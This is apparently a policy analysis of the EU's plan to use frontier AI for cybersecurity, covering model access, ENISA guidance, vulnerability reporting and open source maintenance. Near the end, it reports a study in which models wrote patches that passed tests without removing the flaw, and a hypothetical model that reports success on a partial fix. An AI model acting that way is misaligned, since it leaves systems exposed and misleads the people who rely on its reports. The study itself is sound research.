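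The Commission also plans a mechanism to speed up access for eligible organisations. Providers would give Europeans early notice of planned access programmes, and organisations with access to the same model would share what they learn. Early notice may be the most useful part, because it could let ENISA settle the security terms before a restricted model is released. Sharing would reduce duplicated work. For example, an energy company that has worked out how to filter a model's false alarms could explain its method to others. The Commission does not explain how companies could share such lessons without revealing their own weaknesses.

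The contingency measures for a loss of access respond directly to the June order, but the Action Plan does not list them. The order came without warning on a Friday evening, which suggests that a procedure starting with a committee meeting would be too slow. An organisation in the middle of a scan would need its results stored on its own machines and a second model that it has already tested.

Older models are a realistic fallback. The order did not affect Anthropic's other models, and a downloaded open-weight model would not be affected by any such order. Users could keep looking for flaws with either, though they would probably find fewer than with Mythos 5. A coordinated EU response could, for example, list who has lost access and who most urgently needs a replacement, which individual users cannot do. It could also give Washington a single European contact.

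The Commission only promises to "explore" joint procurement with the Member States, along with other funding instruments, for cases where Europeans need timely access to frontier AI "for general use". A joint contract would help small authorities that cannot negotiate alone, and the provider would have to check one set of security terms instead of dozens. It would not help if the provider did not want to sell, and one foreign order could stop the service for every participant at once.

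### A hypothetical application from a grid operator

An imaginary company with five security staff runs the electricity grid in one region of a Member State. It wants to use Mythos 5.2 to search the software that links its control room to its substations. In this example, the Blueprint exists and the provider has promised to take it into account.

The operator first asks its national authority to confirm that it provides an essential service. It then prepares a separate set of machines, names the two employees who will use the model, and agrees to keep logs and to scan only its own systems. The Blueprint can help a great deal with these steps, since the operator does not have to guess what an American provider considers safe. Once the operator applies, other people decide whether it gets access.

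| Decision | Who makes it | What the Blueprint could change |
|---|---|---|
| Is the operator a genuine critical infrastructure company? | National authority, possibly with ENISA | It could settle this before the operator applies |
| Are its security measures sufficient? | Provider | It could offer a common standard for the provider to adopt |
| Does the operator get the model, and how soon? | Provider | It could recommend criteria and a process |
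| Which version, with which safeguards and at what price? | Provider | Little |
| May people who are not US nationals use the model? | US government | Nothing |
| What does the operator do if access stops? | Operator, with support at EU level | It could prepare a procedure and a fallback |

The US government may be involved well before any export order. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic has been extending Mythos access through Project Glasswing "alongside US government partners", focusing on critical infrastructure organisations that meet strict security requirements. The grid operator fits that description. But if a US official put utilities in Texas first, the operator might notice a long delay in its application without learning the cause.

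Users' nationality could become a problem even after approval. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on the nationality of users. The operator's five security staff are presumably all foreign nationals under American rules, so the operator could lose access to the model within hours even if it followed every condition in its contract.

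If the provider refuses, the plan offers no appeal. The AI Office can demand access to a model under the AI Act, but only for its own evaluations, not for a grid operator's use. The operator could instead turn to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which already gives vetted defenders reduced safeguards on Opus and Sonnet models, with Mythos-class access due to follow, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. It could also hire a security company that has the restricted model, if it is willing to show an outsider its network. Either option might help a team of five with a long list of unpatched systems more than months of correspondence about Mythos.

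### How much voluntary criteria can achieve

ENISA's experience is the best evidence for the Blueprint. In June, Anthropic was willing to give the agency access, but the two sides still had to work out what secure access meant. Published conditions would have given them a text to start from. Every national authority or utility that now applies for access faces a similar negotiation, and usually has fewer lawyers than ENISA.

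Providers also have reasons to cooperate, since they want defenders to use their models and are blamed if a vetted customer turns out to be a criminal. Anthropic has built verification programmes independently of the Blueprint, and a reliable European method of identifying applicants would make them cheaper to run. The Commission also intends the Blueprint to identify safety measures that fit the Code of Practice, so a provider that has signed the Code could cite its use of the Blueprint when the AI Office asks how it controls misuse.

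Lobbying favours organisations that can afford it, such as a large bank that can send people to San Francisco for two months. A municipal water company cannot do this, so published criteria would help it most, even if the bank's wait stayed the same. Helping such organisations seems a stronger argument for the Blueprint than speeding up ENISA's own access, because ENISA already has the Commission and Parliament to press its case.

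The argument against the Blueprint is that it would not address the main obstacles to access. OpenAI gave ENISA GPT-6 Astra within a week and without a Blueprint, so a willing provider with an established contact did not need one. If Techzine's source is right, the British institute did not get Mythos 5.1, even though it is perhaps the most trusted government tester in the world and would presumably have met any reasonable criteria. That would mean the provider was limiting the newest version for reasons unrelated to the applicant's qualifications.

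The September agreement followed a spring of political pressure from Parliament's letter, the Commission's lobbying and the approaching start of the Commission's enforcement powers on 2 August. The Next Web notes that the Commission has not said whether this pressure produced the agreement. If it did, that would suggest access depends on leverage, which guidance does not provide. One case cannot settle this, but it gives the Commission a reason not to treat the Blueprint as a substitute for its legal powers.

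The Blueprint could shorten the wait for organisations that a provider is already inclined to accept, and there may be many of these, but it is unlikely to reverse a refusal. The Commission could find out whether delays or refusals are more common by asking applicants to report when they applied, when they heard back and which version they received. The version matters because a provider could approve every European applicant quickly and still keep its newest model for American partners.

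A foreign government's veto needs a different remedy. The German Marshall Fund article suggests building its proposed transatlantic working group on the cybersecurity mutual recognition agreement that the EU and the United States have committed to pursue under their trade framework. If the United States accepted European vetting as equivalent to its own, it would have less reason to exclude vetted European operators along with all other foreigners. The June order made no exception for allies. Within a week, more than 100 senior American and allied security experts called for its withdrawal, which shows some support in the United States for a narrower rule. The Blueprint could supply the vetting standard for such an agreement, but only the EU and the United States can make it binding.

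## Guidance for organisations and faster handling of vulnerabilities

Most of the plan's second pillar concerns work that organisations can do without access to restricted AI models, such as patching their systems. Under Key Action 4, ENISA is to issue guidance on AI-powered threats and on using AI safely in security work. Under Key Action 5, the Commission, the Member States, ENISA and industry are to adapt the handling of vulnerabilities to the speed at which AI now finds them.

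### What the plan asks of organisations and governments

Most of the European Commission's requests are familiar to security teams. It wants operators of critical infrastructure to apply basic security measures consistently and "harden" their systems, for example by switching off unused functions. Where it suits them, they should adopt "zero trust", a design that checks every user and device at each request, even inside the company's own network. They should also patch more often and be able to patch complex systems at short notice. The newer request is to start using AI tools already on the market, including open source models, to find flaws and detect attacks.

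Banks and other financial firms get the same advice, but their supervisors have gone further. In June the European Systemic Risk Board's *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) put the subject on financial regulators' agenda. On 7 July, the day the Commission presented its plan, the European Central Bank told the large banks it supervises directly to submit AI-cybersecurity action plans by 31 October, according to eWeek's *EU AI Cybersecurity Plan Brings Model Evaluation Into Enterprise Risk Planning*. The plans had to cover governance, resources, timelines, vulnerability management and exposure to suppliers, and the banks' management had to judge whether they had enough staff and money to work faster.

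The supervisor's letter, with its deadline, is a much stronger push than guidance, but it went to a sector that needed it less than most. ENISA (2026) ranks banking, electricity and telecommunications as the most mature of the highly critical sectors. The plan offers mainly advice to public administrations, which are in a far worse position. According to it-daily's report on ENISA's findings, about a third of them have no structured way of ensuring that their managers understand cybersecurity, and they often take more than three months to patch.

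The Commission wants ENISA's guidance to take account of small businesses, which it considers the most vulnerable to attack. The companies and authorities that ENISA consulted asked for more, including access to the latest AI models for small firms. A company with 20 employees rarely has anyone who could use such a model. For a firm of that size, faster patching mostly depends on automatic software updates and on how quickly its IT supplier works.

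The legal tasks fall to Member States. The first is to transpose NIS2 into national law, which was due by 17 October 2024. In May 2025 the Commission sent formal warnings to 19 of the 27 Member States because they had not reported full transposition, which left eight that had. Germany and others have since passed their laws, so the total in December 2026 is higher than eight. The Commission gives no count in the Action Plan but still asks for transposition "as a matter of urgency". A national authority cannot enforce duties under NIS2 until its parliament has created them.

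The Commission also "strongly" encourages Member States to use the EU Cybersecurity Reserve for prevention. Governments normally call on the Reserve's private companies after a large attack. The Cyber Solidarity Act lets governments convert unused services into preventive work, and the Commission suggests vulnerability scans, automated penetration tests (simulated break-ins) and risk monitoring, with advice on what to patch. A hospital cannot apply itself, so a national authority must apply on its behalf. Fewer services will be left to convert in a year with many attacks. Scans find flaws but do not provide staff to fix them, so they help most where an organisation does not know what it is running.

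### ENISA's guidance since July

ENISA published its note on frontier AI on 7 July, together with the plan. The agency had been working on the note since early May and promises to align its recommendations with the plan later. The note is therefore more a starting point for Key Action 4 than a result of it.

ENISA advises defenders to treat every system as if an attacker were already inside. It recommends monitoring all computers and cloud services, dividing networks into segments so that an intruder cannot move freely, and using AI to sort alerts while people review the decisions. It also sets a very ambitious target of detecting and responding to an attack in under ten minutes. The reasoning is that attackers can build an exploit for a newly published flaw within 15 minutes, and that the median time from first access to data theft has fallen to 72 minutes. ENISA also cites research by Palo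 Alto Networks, which found that in 75% of breaches the victim's logs contained signs of the attack, scattered across different tools. Palo Alto Networks sells products that bring such signs together, so the figure deserves some caution.

The note advises national authorities to scan critical infrastructure themselves and to require operators to confirm each year that they meet a basic zero-trust standard and can respond to incidents. ENISA also warns that the number of reported incidents could rise, because more organisations now have to report them and AI may cause more of them, and that a national response team could face several large ones at once. It advises governments to decide beforehand which incidents to handle first and to include private companies in their crisis plans.

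ENISA is less certain about automated patching. It expects some providers of critical services will have to let software install patches without waiting for a committee's approval. A faulty update could then cause an outage, and checking AI-written patches may cause new delays. ENISA expects large organisations to manage automated patching sooner than small ones. It does not say when an operator should accept the risk, which is probably what operators most want to know.

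ENISA's other publications since July serve different purposes. It has issued a manual, a video tutorial, a glossary and FAQs for companies that must report under the Cyber Resilience Act. The September Threat Landscape and the November assessment describe the situation but give little instruction. ENISA does not appear to have issued a second guidance document on AI-powered threats by early December. The part of Key Action 4 about using AI tools safely has received the least attention. The July note recommends human oversight and audit trails but leaves national authorities to develop the frameworks for deploying such tools.

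### One flaw, from the finder to the hospital

A hypothetical case shows where Key Action 5 would make a difference. A researcher in Lisbon, using an AI tool, finds a flaw in a remote-access program made by a company in Munich. A hospital in Ghent uses the program to let doctors work from home.

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the manufacturer. If the manufacturer does not answer, the researcher can turn to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), whose role under NIS2 includes mediating between the two. Each Member State must have a national policy on this process. Researchers commonly give a manufacturer about 90 days before they publish. That delay made sense when nobody else was likely to find the same flaw in the meantime. According to the Dutch cybersecurity centre, which ENISA cites, autonomous AI agents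 remove the advantage of finding a flaw in private.

The Commission wants Member States to update their vulnerability disclosure policies to deal with AI-enabled exploitation, the NIS Cooperation Group to revise its guidance on those policies, and the EU to review whether the underlying international ISO/IEC standards are still suitable. It does not specify how the policies should change, including whether disclosure deadlines should be shorter. A shorter deadline would reduce the risk that an attacker finds the flaw first, but would give the vendor less time to test its fix. International standards usually take years to revise, so national policies are likely to change first, and perhaps differently in each of the 27 Member States. The NIS Cooperation Group does not seem to have published revised guidance by early December.

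Engineers in Munich have to confirm that the flaw is real and decide how urgent it is. Their queue may be long. eWeek reports that Mythos alone produced 23,019 candidate findings, and someone has to check each one. The Commission promises manufacturers and users "clear EU-wide, risk-based guidance" on what to fix first, in line with the Cyber Resilience Act and NIS2, but it has not set a date for this.

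Once a fix exists, the company publishes an advisory and the flaw gets an entry in the European Union Vulnerability Database. ENISA told TechNadu that manufacturers can save their customers time by using CSAF, a standard machine-readable format for advisories. The hospital's systems could then automatically match the advisory against a list of installed programs. Under the plan, ENISA is to make sure the database can handle AI-assisted discovery and to connect it better with national and global databases. ENISA said in July that it, manufacturers and national teams may need more capacity to handle a large wave of new flaws.

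So far the manufacturer has had no duty to report the flaw to any authority, but it must do so if attackers start to exploit it. Since 11 September 2026 the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities, and severe incidents that affect the security of their products, through ENISA's Single Reporting Platform. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) sets out the deadlines.

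| Report | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or other protective measure | Within one month of the 72-hour notification |

A manufacturer that learns of an attack at nine on Monday morning must send an early warning by nine on Tuesday and a fuller notification by nine on Thursday. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the early warning only needs to state that a reportable event has occurred and in which Member States the product is available. Freshfields' *Cyber Resilience Act reporting obligations take effect on 11 September 2026* (2026) points out that the duty also covers products that were on the market before the Cyber Resilience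 Act applies in full.

The report goes to ENISA and to the CSIRT of the country where the manufacturer has its main establishment, in this case Germany. The German team must pass it on without delay to its counterparts wherever the product is available, including Belgium. In exceptional cases, it may hold the report back on security grounds, under detailed conditions that the European Commission adopted in December 2025. The exception is justified because a report on an unpatched flaw would be very useful to a criminal, and every further recipient increases the risk of a leak.

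The manufacturer must also inform affected users, though it need not tell the public. This notice may be the most useful part of the procedure for the hospital. If the hospital learns that attackers are using the flaw, it can disconnect the program from the internet the same day and have doctors come in, even if the patch takes another two weeks.

The platform was live by mid-September, according to *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026). ComplexDiscovery described several limits at launch. Companies could not connect their own systems to the platform, so a person had to fill in a form for every report. If the platform was down, ENISA advised waiting. The platform also did not accept voluntary reports, which excluded nearly all the flaws that AI finds before any attacker uses them. An upgrade followed on 20 October. The main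 change described on ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page is a new way for companies to invite additional representatives.

ComplexDiscovery also notes that the Act's article on penalties is not among the provisions that apply early. If that is right, authorities could not fine a company for late reporting until 11 December 2027. Large manufacturers will probably report anyway, since customers and insurers would ask questions later, but small ones without a legal department may not hurry. The duty and the platform come from the Cyber Resilience Act and would exist without the plan. The plan adds only a request that ENISA prepare the platform for more reports.

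Finally, the hospital has to install the patch. Its technicians test the update and find a time when doctors can do without remote access. The Commission calls this step "the greater challenge" and "of utmost urgency", but the plan is vaguest about it. The plan proposes that Member States address it through existing networks, such as the NIS Cooperation Group. It provides no money for technicians and no common rule on when a hospital may interrupt a service to patch.

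### Is patching really the bottleneck?

More than 100,000 vulnerabilities were recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Microsoft alone fixed over 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any previous full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026).

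Attackers exploit only a small share of these flaws, about 1.4% according to VulnCheck, which says that the share has hardly changed. But the total number of flaws has doubled, so this works out at roughly 1,400 exploited flaws so far in 2026, against fewer than 700 at the same rate in 2025. The 2026 figure may still rise, because attackers sometimes take months to exploit a flaw.

ENISA's November assessment supports the Commission's view that patches arrive too slowly. *EU cyber scores look healthy* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 45% of the IT service management providers ENISA surveyed took more than three months to install critical patches on critical systems, and 43% had gone a full year without any cybersecurity assessment. These companies run systems for others, so one slow provider can leave hundreds of customers exposed, many of them small firms with no other technicians. The survey does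 not show how many slow providers suffered a break-in as a result.

The same assessment casts doubt on how much policy documents can do about it. Zorz reports that Member States average 71.53 out of 100 on ENISA's index of national policy and practice. They score 89.91 on managing the security of suppliers, with 25 countries at the advanced level. Yet 37% of the organisations surveyed named supply chain risk as the hardest NIS2 requirement to carry out, and outside banking more than a third felt mostly unprepared. European governments already have a lot of good policy on paper, so another round of guidance under Key Action 4 would add to an area where they are already strong.

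British evidence from the autumn also supports basic security work. Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI* summarises earlier guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre for defenders on flaws found with frontier AI. On 24 November the centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial models. The centre found nothing new in their methods, but the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks it had seen.

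This evidence strongly supports the Commission's emphasis on fundamentals and suggests that a hospital without Mythos can still protect itself against most current attacks. It gives weaker support for patching alone, because good practice also includes strong passwords, backups and divided networks. The British centre could also count only the attacks that somebody noticed.

Faster patching has two other limits. Attackers exploit some flaws before a patch exists, as CERT-EU warned in April. An operator that installed every patch within an hour would still be exposed to such attacks, and would have to rely on monitoring and on keeping the vulnerable system off the internet. Somebody also has to confirm and rank the reports before anyone can patch, and ENISA's July note identifies this sorting, together with repair, as a tighter constraint than discovery. Delays therefore build up in several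 places, and an operator that only speeds up installation may install the wrong patches.

The threat may also be greater than ENISA's rating of "substantial". According to Zorz, the rating does not yet include the effect of AI, which the agency is still evaluating.

### A queue of 200 reports a week

A simple example shows why the sorting matters. A security team receives 200 vulnerability reports a week that concern its systems, but has the staff to fix only 50. The queue grows by 150 a week, reaching 1,500 after ten weeks and 7,800 after a year. No realistic amount of overtime would solve this, because the team would have to work four times as fast just to stop the queue from growing.

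At an exploitation rate of 1.4%, however, attackers would use only about three of each week's 200 flaws. The team can fix 50, so it has far more capacity than it needs if it picks the right ones.

If the team picks its 50 flaws at random each week, each of the three dangerous ones has a one in four chance of being fixed. The team would fix none of them in about 42% of weeks and all three in only about 1.5%. Over a year, it would leave open more than 100 flaws that attackers go on to use. A ranking method that put 90% of the dangerous flaws into each week's 50 would cut this to about 15 a year with the same staff. Doubling the team's output to 100 random fixes a week would help less, leaving about 73 open.

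In practice, one update often removes dozens of flaws, so 200 reports may need far fewer than 200 installations. The 1.4% is also an average over all recorded software, and the hospital's own rate could be well above or below it, depending on which programs it uses. A remote-access program that faces the internet, for example, attracts many more attackers than a drawing program on an office computer.

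ENISA recommends two aids that help a team rank vulnerability reports instead of working through them in order of arrival. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates how likely attackers are to use a given flaw in the next 30 days. The Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) lets a manufacturer state whether a flaw in a component affects its product. If the hospital's program contains a faulty library but never calls the faulty part, a VEX statement can take that flaw off the list.

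But nobody knows in advance which three flaws attackers will choose. The 1.4% is a count made after investigators have found the victims. EPSS bases its scores on the pattern of past attacks, and AI may be changing that pattern. Attackers used to ignore many flaws because writing an exploit took weeks of skilled work and the reward was small. When a model can write the exploit in an hour, some of those flaws become worth using, and EPSS will rate them too low.

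Chained attacks, which combine several flaws, make the ranking harder still. One flaw might reveal a user name, another might let that user read a settings file, and the file might contain an administrator's password. A team that ranks flaws separately would put each one near the bottom. For this reason, ENISA warns that organisations can no longer treat low-risk vulnerabilities as harmless. To spot such a chain, the team would need to know how its own systems connect, and no European database can provide that information.

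Active attacks are the surest sign that a flaw should be a top priority, and manufacturers must now report them within 24 hours. A report may come early enough to protect everyone but the first victims. The benefit to the hospital in Ghent depends on how soon the manufacturer or the Belgian response team passes on a warning that names the product, and on whether someone at the hospital has the authority to act on it the same day.

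## Fixing open source software and automating repairs

A hospital that uses open source software, whose code anyone may read, change and reuse, may depend on a volunteer maintainer with a full-time job elsewhere to write patches. Key Action 6 is a campaign to find help for such maintainers. Key Action 7 is a competition to build AI that can take over part of the repair work.

### Why a small library matters to a power grid

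Programmers usually build software partly from existing components, such as a library that compresses files or encrypts a connection, and many of these are open source. The same library can end up in a bank's payment system, a hospital scanner and a substation's control software, often without the operators knowing. A flaw in the library can expose all of them, but a single repair to the original library can protect everyone who installs it.

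The European Commission wants to start with open source because critical infrastructure uses so much of it. It cites a 2026 report by Black Duck, which found open source in 98% of codebases (a codebase is the complete code of an application). The Commission adds that about 80% of codebases in critical infrastructure contain a high-risk or critical vulnerability. This is the lowest of the sector figures in its footnote, which are 80% for internet and software infrastructure, 87% for transport and aerospace, 88% for both manufacturing and healthcare, and 89% for energy.

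Black Duck sells tools that find such flaws, so it benefits when the problem looks large. Attackers cannot always exploit a vulnerable component, because the program may never use the faulty part. The figures therefore show how widespread flawed components are, but not how many systems an attacker could break into.

Another drawback of open code, as the Commission acknowledges, is that attackers can search it with AI too. Milinkovich of the Eclipse Foundation replies that AI tools can increasingly reconstruct source code from finished proprietary programs, so secrecy protects companies less and less.

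### Who maintains the code

The European Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026), published a month before the Action Plan, describes how open source projects work. Informal groups of volunteers run some projects, sometimes under a foundation. Large companies, mostly from outside Europe, manage others and sell proprietary additions. Specialist firms earn their money by installing and supporting open source software.

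Foundations look after most shared open source components, and large American and Chinese technology companies supply much of the funding and code for them. Europe's share varies by project. In Linux 6.15, for example, the German companies SUSE and Linutronix contributed 3.8% and 2.0% of the changes.

Most maintainers receive no pay, according to Tech.eu's *Chronic underfunding of open source software poses strategic risk* (2025). The EU has allocated €800 million to open source in its current long-term budget, but the Commission admits that this funding lacks a strategic focus on keeping projects going. A grant for a new feature usually ends when the feature is ready, but the code needs repairs for as long as people use it.

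### The security measures in the EU Open Source Strategy

The Commission plans to list, with ENISA's support, the open source software and infrastructure where Europe is most exposed. It also plans an Open Source Maintenance Instrument to support the upkeep of essential components. The instrument should give Europe the capacity to "fork" a project, which means copying the code and developing it separately, for instance when the original maintainers have given up.

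A contingency programme would keep European copies of the most critical source code and software packages, and the means to turn them into working programs. A European hospital could then still get its updates if a foreign download site went offline. The Commission will also speed up voluntary attestations that a project meets EU security rules, and promote experiments in which AI helps software to detect and repair its own flaws. It also warns that using AI to write code faster at the expense of security may introduce many design flaws.

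The EU aims to mobilise €2 billion over seven years for the whole strategy, or about €286 million a year, according to the Free Software Foundation Europe's *EU Tech Sovereignty* (2026). The foundation considers this too little. The Commission's description of the Maintenance Instrument includes no separate budget for it.

Maintainers, companies and researchers had asked for a dedicated EU Sovereign Tech Fund in OpenForum Europe's *European Industry and Civil Society Call for Open Source Maintenance Funding* (2026), a public letter of 8 May. An earlier proposal for such a fund put its budget at €350 million or more over seven years. The Commission could match that with less than a fifth of the strategy's money. Germany's own Sovereign Tech Fund, which inspired the idea, invested €23 million in more than 60 projects in its first two years, or less than €400,000 each on average. It also set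 up a programme that helps maintainers deal with vulnerabilities, which Tarakiyee describes in *Join the Bug Resilience Program and get support for vulnerability management!*

Open source organisations mostly welcomed the strategy. The Open Source Initiative wrote in *OSI welcomes the European Union’s “Tech Sovereignty” package* that the Commission has addressed its requests for maintenance funding. The Eclipse Foundation praised the new instrument and ENISA's work on exposed components.

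The European Commission will track what share of the listed components the instrument actively supports, according to its *Annexes to the Communication on European Tech Sovereignty* (2026). It sets no target, but the figure would at least show how many critical components get no help. The Action Plan has no comparable measure for its own campaign.

### How the resilience campaign should work

The Critical Open Source Resilience Campaign brings part of the strategy forward. ENISA's first task is to speed up the mapping of critical components. The Cyber Resilience Act will eventually make this easier by requiring manufacturers to produce a "software bill of materials", a list of the components in each product. National authorities can request these lists and, with ENISA's support, work out which components Europe depends on most. But the Act does not apply in full until December 2027, so ENISA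 can hardly rely on it for a pilot in 2026.

ENISA will therefore begin with a preliminary list. The Commission says "agreed criteria" will inform the list but does not specify them. ENISA could start with FOSSEPS, an earlier project that includes an inventory of critical open source software in European public services. The Commission also used information from FOSSEPS to organise a first round of rewards for researchers who find flaws in such software. However, a ministry and a power station run different programs, so ENISA would need to add industrial software to the inventory.

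The next step is to match projects on the list with sponsors. A sponsor could be a Member State, an EU body such as CERT-EU, an infrastructure operator, a manufacturer or another organisation that can help. The sponsor would work closely with the maintainers and could lend them skilled staff, AI models or tools. For example, an electricity company might let one of its engineers spend two days a week checking reports about an encryption library the company uses.

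The Commission says the campaign will reinforce the projects' existing governance and ways of working, which suggests maintainers will keep the final say over their code. They may need that protection, since a sponsor could push for the repairs that matter most to its own business. A sponsor may also learn about flaws before anyone has fixed them. The Action Plan sets no confidentiality rules for sponsors, so ENISA will have to write them before the first match.

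ENISA will also build a catalogue of AI-powered services for patching and repairing open source software. This would suit maintainers who need better tools more than extra people. The plan does not say who will pay for the services, and unpaid volunteers are unlikely to buy them. Separately, governments and other eligible users can ask companies in the EU Cybersecurity Reserve to scan critical infrastructure for vulnerable open source components.

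The pilot's results will inform the Maintenance Instrument. They could show how much work a typical component needs and which components attract no sponsor. Identifying the unsponsored components may be more valuable, because they need public money most. CERT-EU or a national government could also sponsor components, but neither has to.

The Open Source Initiative's *Keeping Europe safe and advancing Open Source* calls for a more direct approach, in which the EU would fund ENISA's support for security audits, simulated attacks and rewards for finding flaws in widely used projects. This would help components without a sponsor. But all three methods mainly produce more findings, and many maintainers already have more than they can handle.

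The pilot was due to start by the end of 2026. As of 5 December, ENISA does not appear to have announced a launch.

### What happened to the flaws that Anthropic found

Anthropic's public ledger, which tracks what happens to flaws that the company's models find in open source projects, is probably the best evidence of what such a campaign would face. Garrity (2026) reviewed the ledger's figures for the security firm VulnCheck in September, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, and again two months later, in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives the count of flaws reported to maintainers in November.

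| Status | September review | November review |
|---|---|---|
| All findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Entered in the public ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |

Between the two reviews, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings but recorded only 15 more fixes. By November, about 4% of the flaws in the "reported" and "fixed" rows had a recorded fix. If checking and repairing a flaw takes one working day, the 4,866 without one would take one person about 22 years. At €100,000 a year, that would cost €2.2 million, which is little compared with the EU strategy's budget, and finding enough people who know the code would be harder than funding the work.

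The ledger probably makes the result look worse than it is. It covers only the flaws that Anthropic reports to open source projects. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco also repair flaws in their own software, which the ledger doesn't include. Anthropic also updates the ledger irregularly and made no changes between 22 May and early September, so maintainers may have already fixed some of the flaws it lists as open.

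VulnCheck also found 442 CVEs, the standard public records of known flaws, that credit Anthropic. That is twice the number of fixes recorded in the ledger. Software makers often publish a CVE when a fix is ready, so the ledger may be missing some fixes. However, the two counts may cover different software, so the difference does not prove that hundreds are missing.

VulnCheck also notes that attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 flaws, and considers the findings underwhelming. But the number would also be low if maintainers repaired the flaws before attackers found them. Many of the records are recent, so the number could still rise.

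### Maintainers' complaints about AI reports

Maintainers were complaining about AI reports before Glasswing. In July 2025 Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data transfer tool curl, published a blog post about worthless AI-written reports, titled "Death by a thousand slops". Anthropic cites the post in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) and accepts that maintainers used to receive mostly "slop", but argues that the reports are now of high quality. On CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, the best models found under 20% of the flaws in early 2025 and over 85% in 2026.

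Even with better models, people still need to check the results. By 8 October, Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but had reviewed only about 6,000 of them by hand. It calls this manual review its bottleneck. In response, it offers OSS Scanner, a free service that regularly scans projects whose maintainers sign up. Projects that cannot handle more reports do not have to join.

VulnCheck objects that OSS Scanner shifts the work of checking findings from Anthropic to the maintainers. It reports that curl rejected 19 of 34 published reports because they did not describe vulnerabilities, while Anthropic says 94.2% of its findings are correct. The figures could both be right if Anthropic counts any real programming error and curl counts only those an attacker could exploit. Maintainers would still have to spend time investigating harmless errors reported as urgent security flaws.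 However, one project's experience is not enough to judge the whole service.

These complaints suggest that the EU campaign most needs sponsors who provide engineers to reproduce each reported flaw, remove duplicates and discard harmless cases. That would save maintainers a lot of time, whereas paying only for another AI scan could make the queue longer. That fits the Eclipse Foundation's experience with Mythos.

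### How good are AI-written patches?

AI can also draft the repair, but a plausible patch may leave part of the flaw in place. Suppose three functions in a program pass unchecked data to the same routine, and an attacker can crash the program through any of them. A model might add a check to one function, test only that function and report success, even though the attacker could still use the other two.

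In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of 1Password, a security software company, report that they often found this kind of partial repair. They asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both with the safeguards meant for vetted security users, to patch six serious and complex flaws in real software.

In some trials the models had a single attempt, in others they could improve the patch with the help of an automatic checker, and in the rest they explored the code freely. The researchers also varied the instructions and the accuracy of the information they gave the models. They counted a patch as successful only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw and did not wrongly change how the program worked.

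Both models had a low success rate under this strict definition. They often repaired only some of the vulnerable code, or added fragile checks that passed the tests without removing the cause of the vulnerability. Some patches subtly changed the program's behaviour. Mierczuk and colleagues conclude that highly automated repair systems are currently more likely to change a program's behaviour, add new flaws or hide old ones than to fix the known flaw.

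That conclusion may be too pessimistic for ordinary flaws, since the six were chosen for their difficulty. Anthropic and OpenAI have also released stronger models since the study began in May. The researchers think AI can help with repairs on a large scale if skilled engineers who know the code keep it within tight limits. This view supports the campaign's plan to have sponsors work alongside maintainers, but it counts against replacing those maintainers.

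### The EU Grand Challenge

The Grand Challenge should produce an AI system that assists security teams at every stage of a repair. Cybersecurity and AI companies, researchers, infrastructure operators and open source communities would take part. They would test promising systems under realistic operating conditions, and organisations across Europe should eventually be able to use the results. The Commission will organise the challenge with the European Cybersecurity Competence Centre and ENISA.

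The idea came partly from a public letter that the Commission cites in the plan. Professors and researchers from Dutch universities initiated the letter, according to Security Delta's *AIxCC Launches Call for Support* (12 May 2026). Hundreds of researchers at European universities backed it, as did the Cyber Security Raad, the Dutch cybersecurity council. Security Delta, a Dutch network of security organisations, also signed it.

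The researchers asked for more than the Commission has offered. They wanted teams to study how attackers might use AI in future as well as build defensive systems, and above all they wanted Europe to train people with the necessary expertise. The Commission's narrower focus on repair gives entrants a clearer goal and addresses the work where maintainers need most help. But people who have never studied AI-driven attacks may find it harder to judge which repairs will stop those attacks.

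The Action Plan does not specify a prize, budget, entry rules or timetable for the Grand Challenge. The Challenge is due in the last quarter of 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have announced a launch by 5 December. The Challenge is separate from a research call from the European Cybersecurity Competence Centre (2026), which includes €20 million for tools that make software and hardware development more secure. The Centre published that call in March, four months before the plan, and applications closed on 15 September.

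### What the American competition achieved

The US has already run a similar competition. DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, and its health counterpart held the two-year AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Teams built systems that had to find and patch flaws without human help. The organisers planted flaws in real open source projects, including the Linux kernel and the web server Nginx, and knew where these flaws were, which let them check the answers. In an earlier round with five projects, the systems found flaws in all five and patched some in four, according to The Record.

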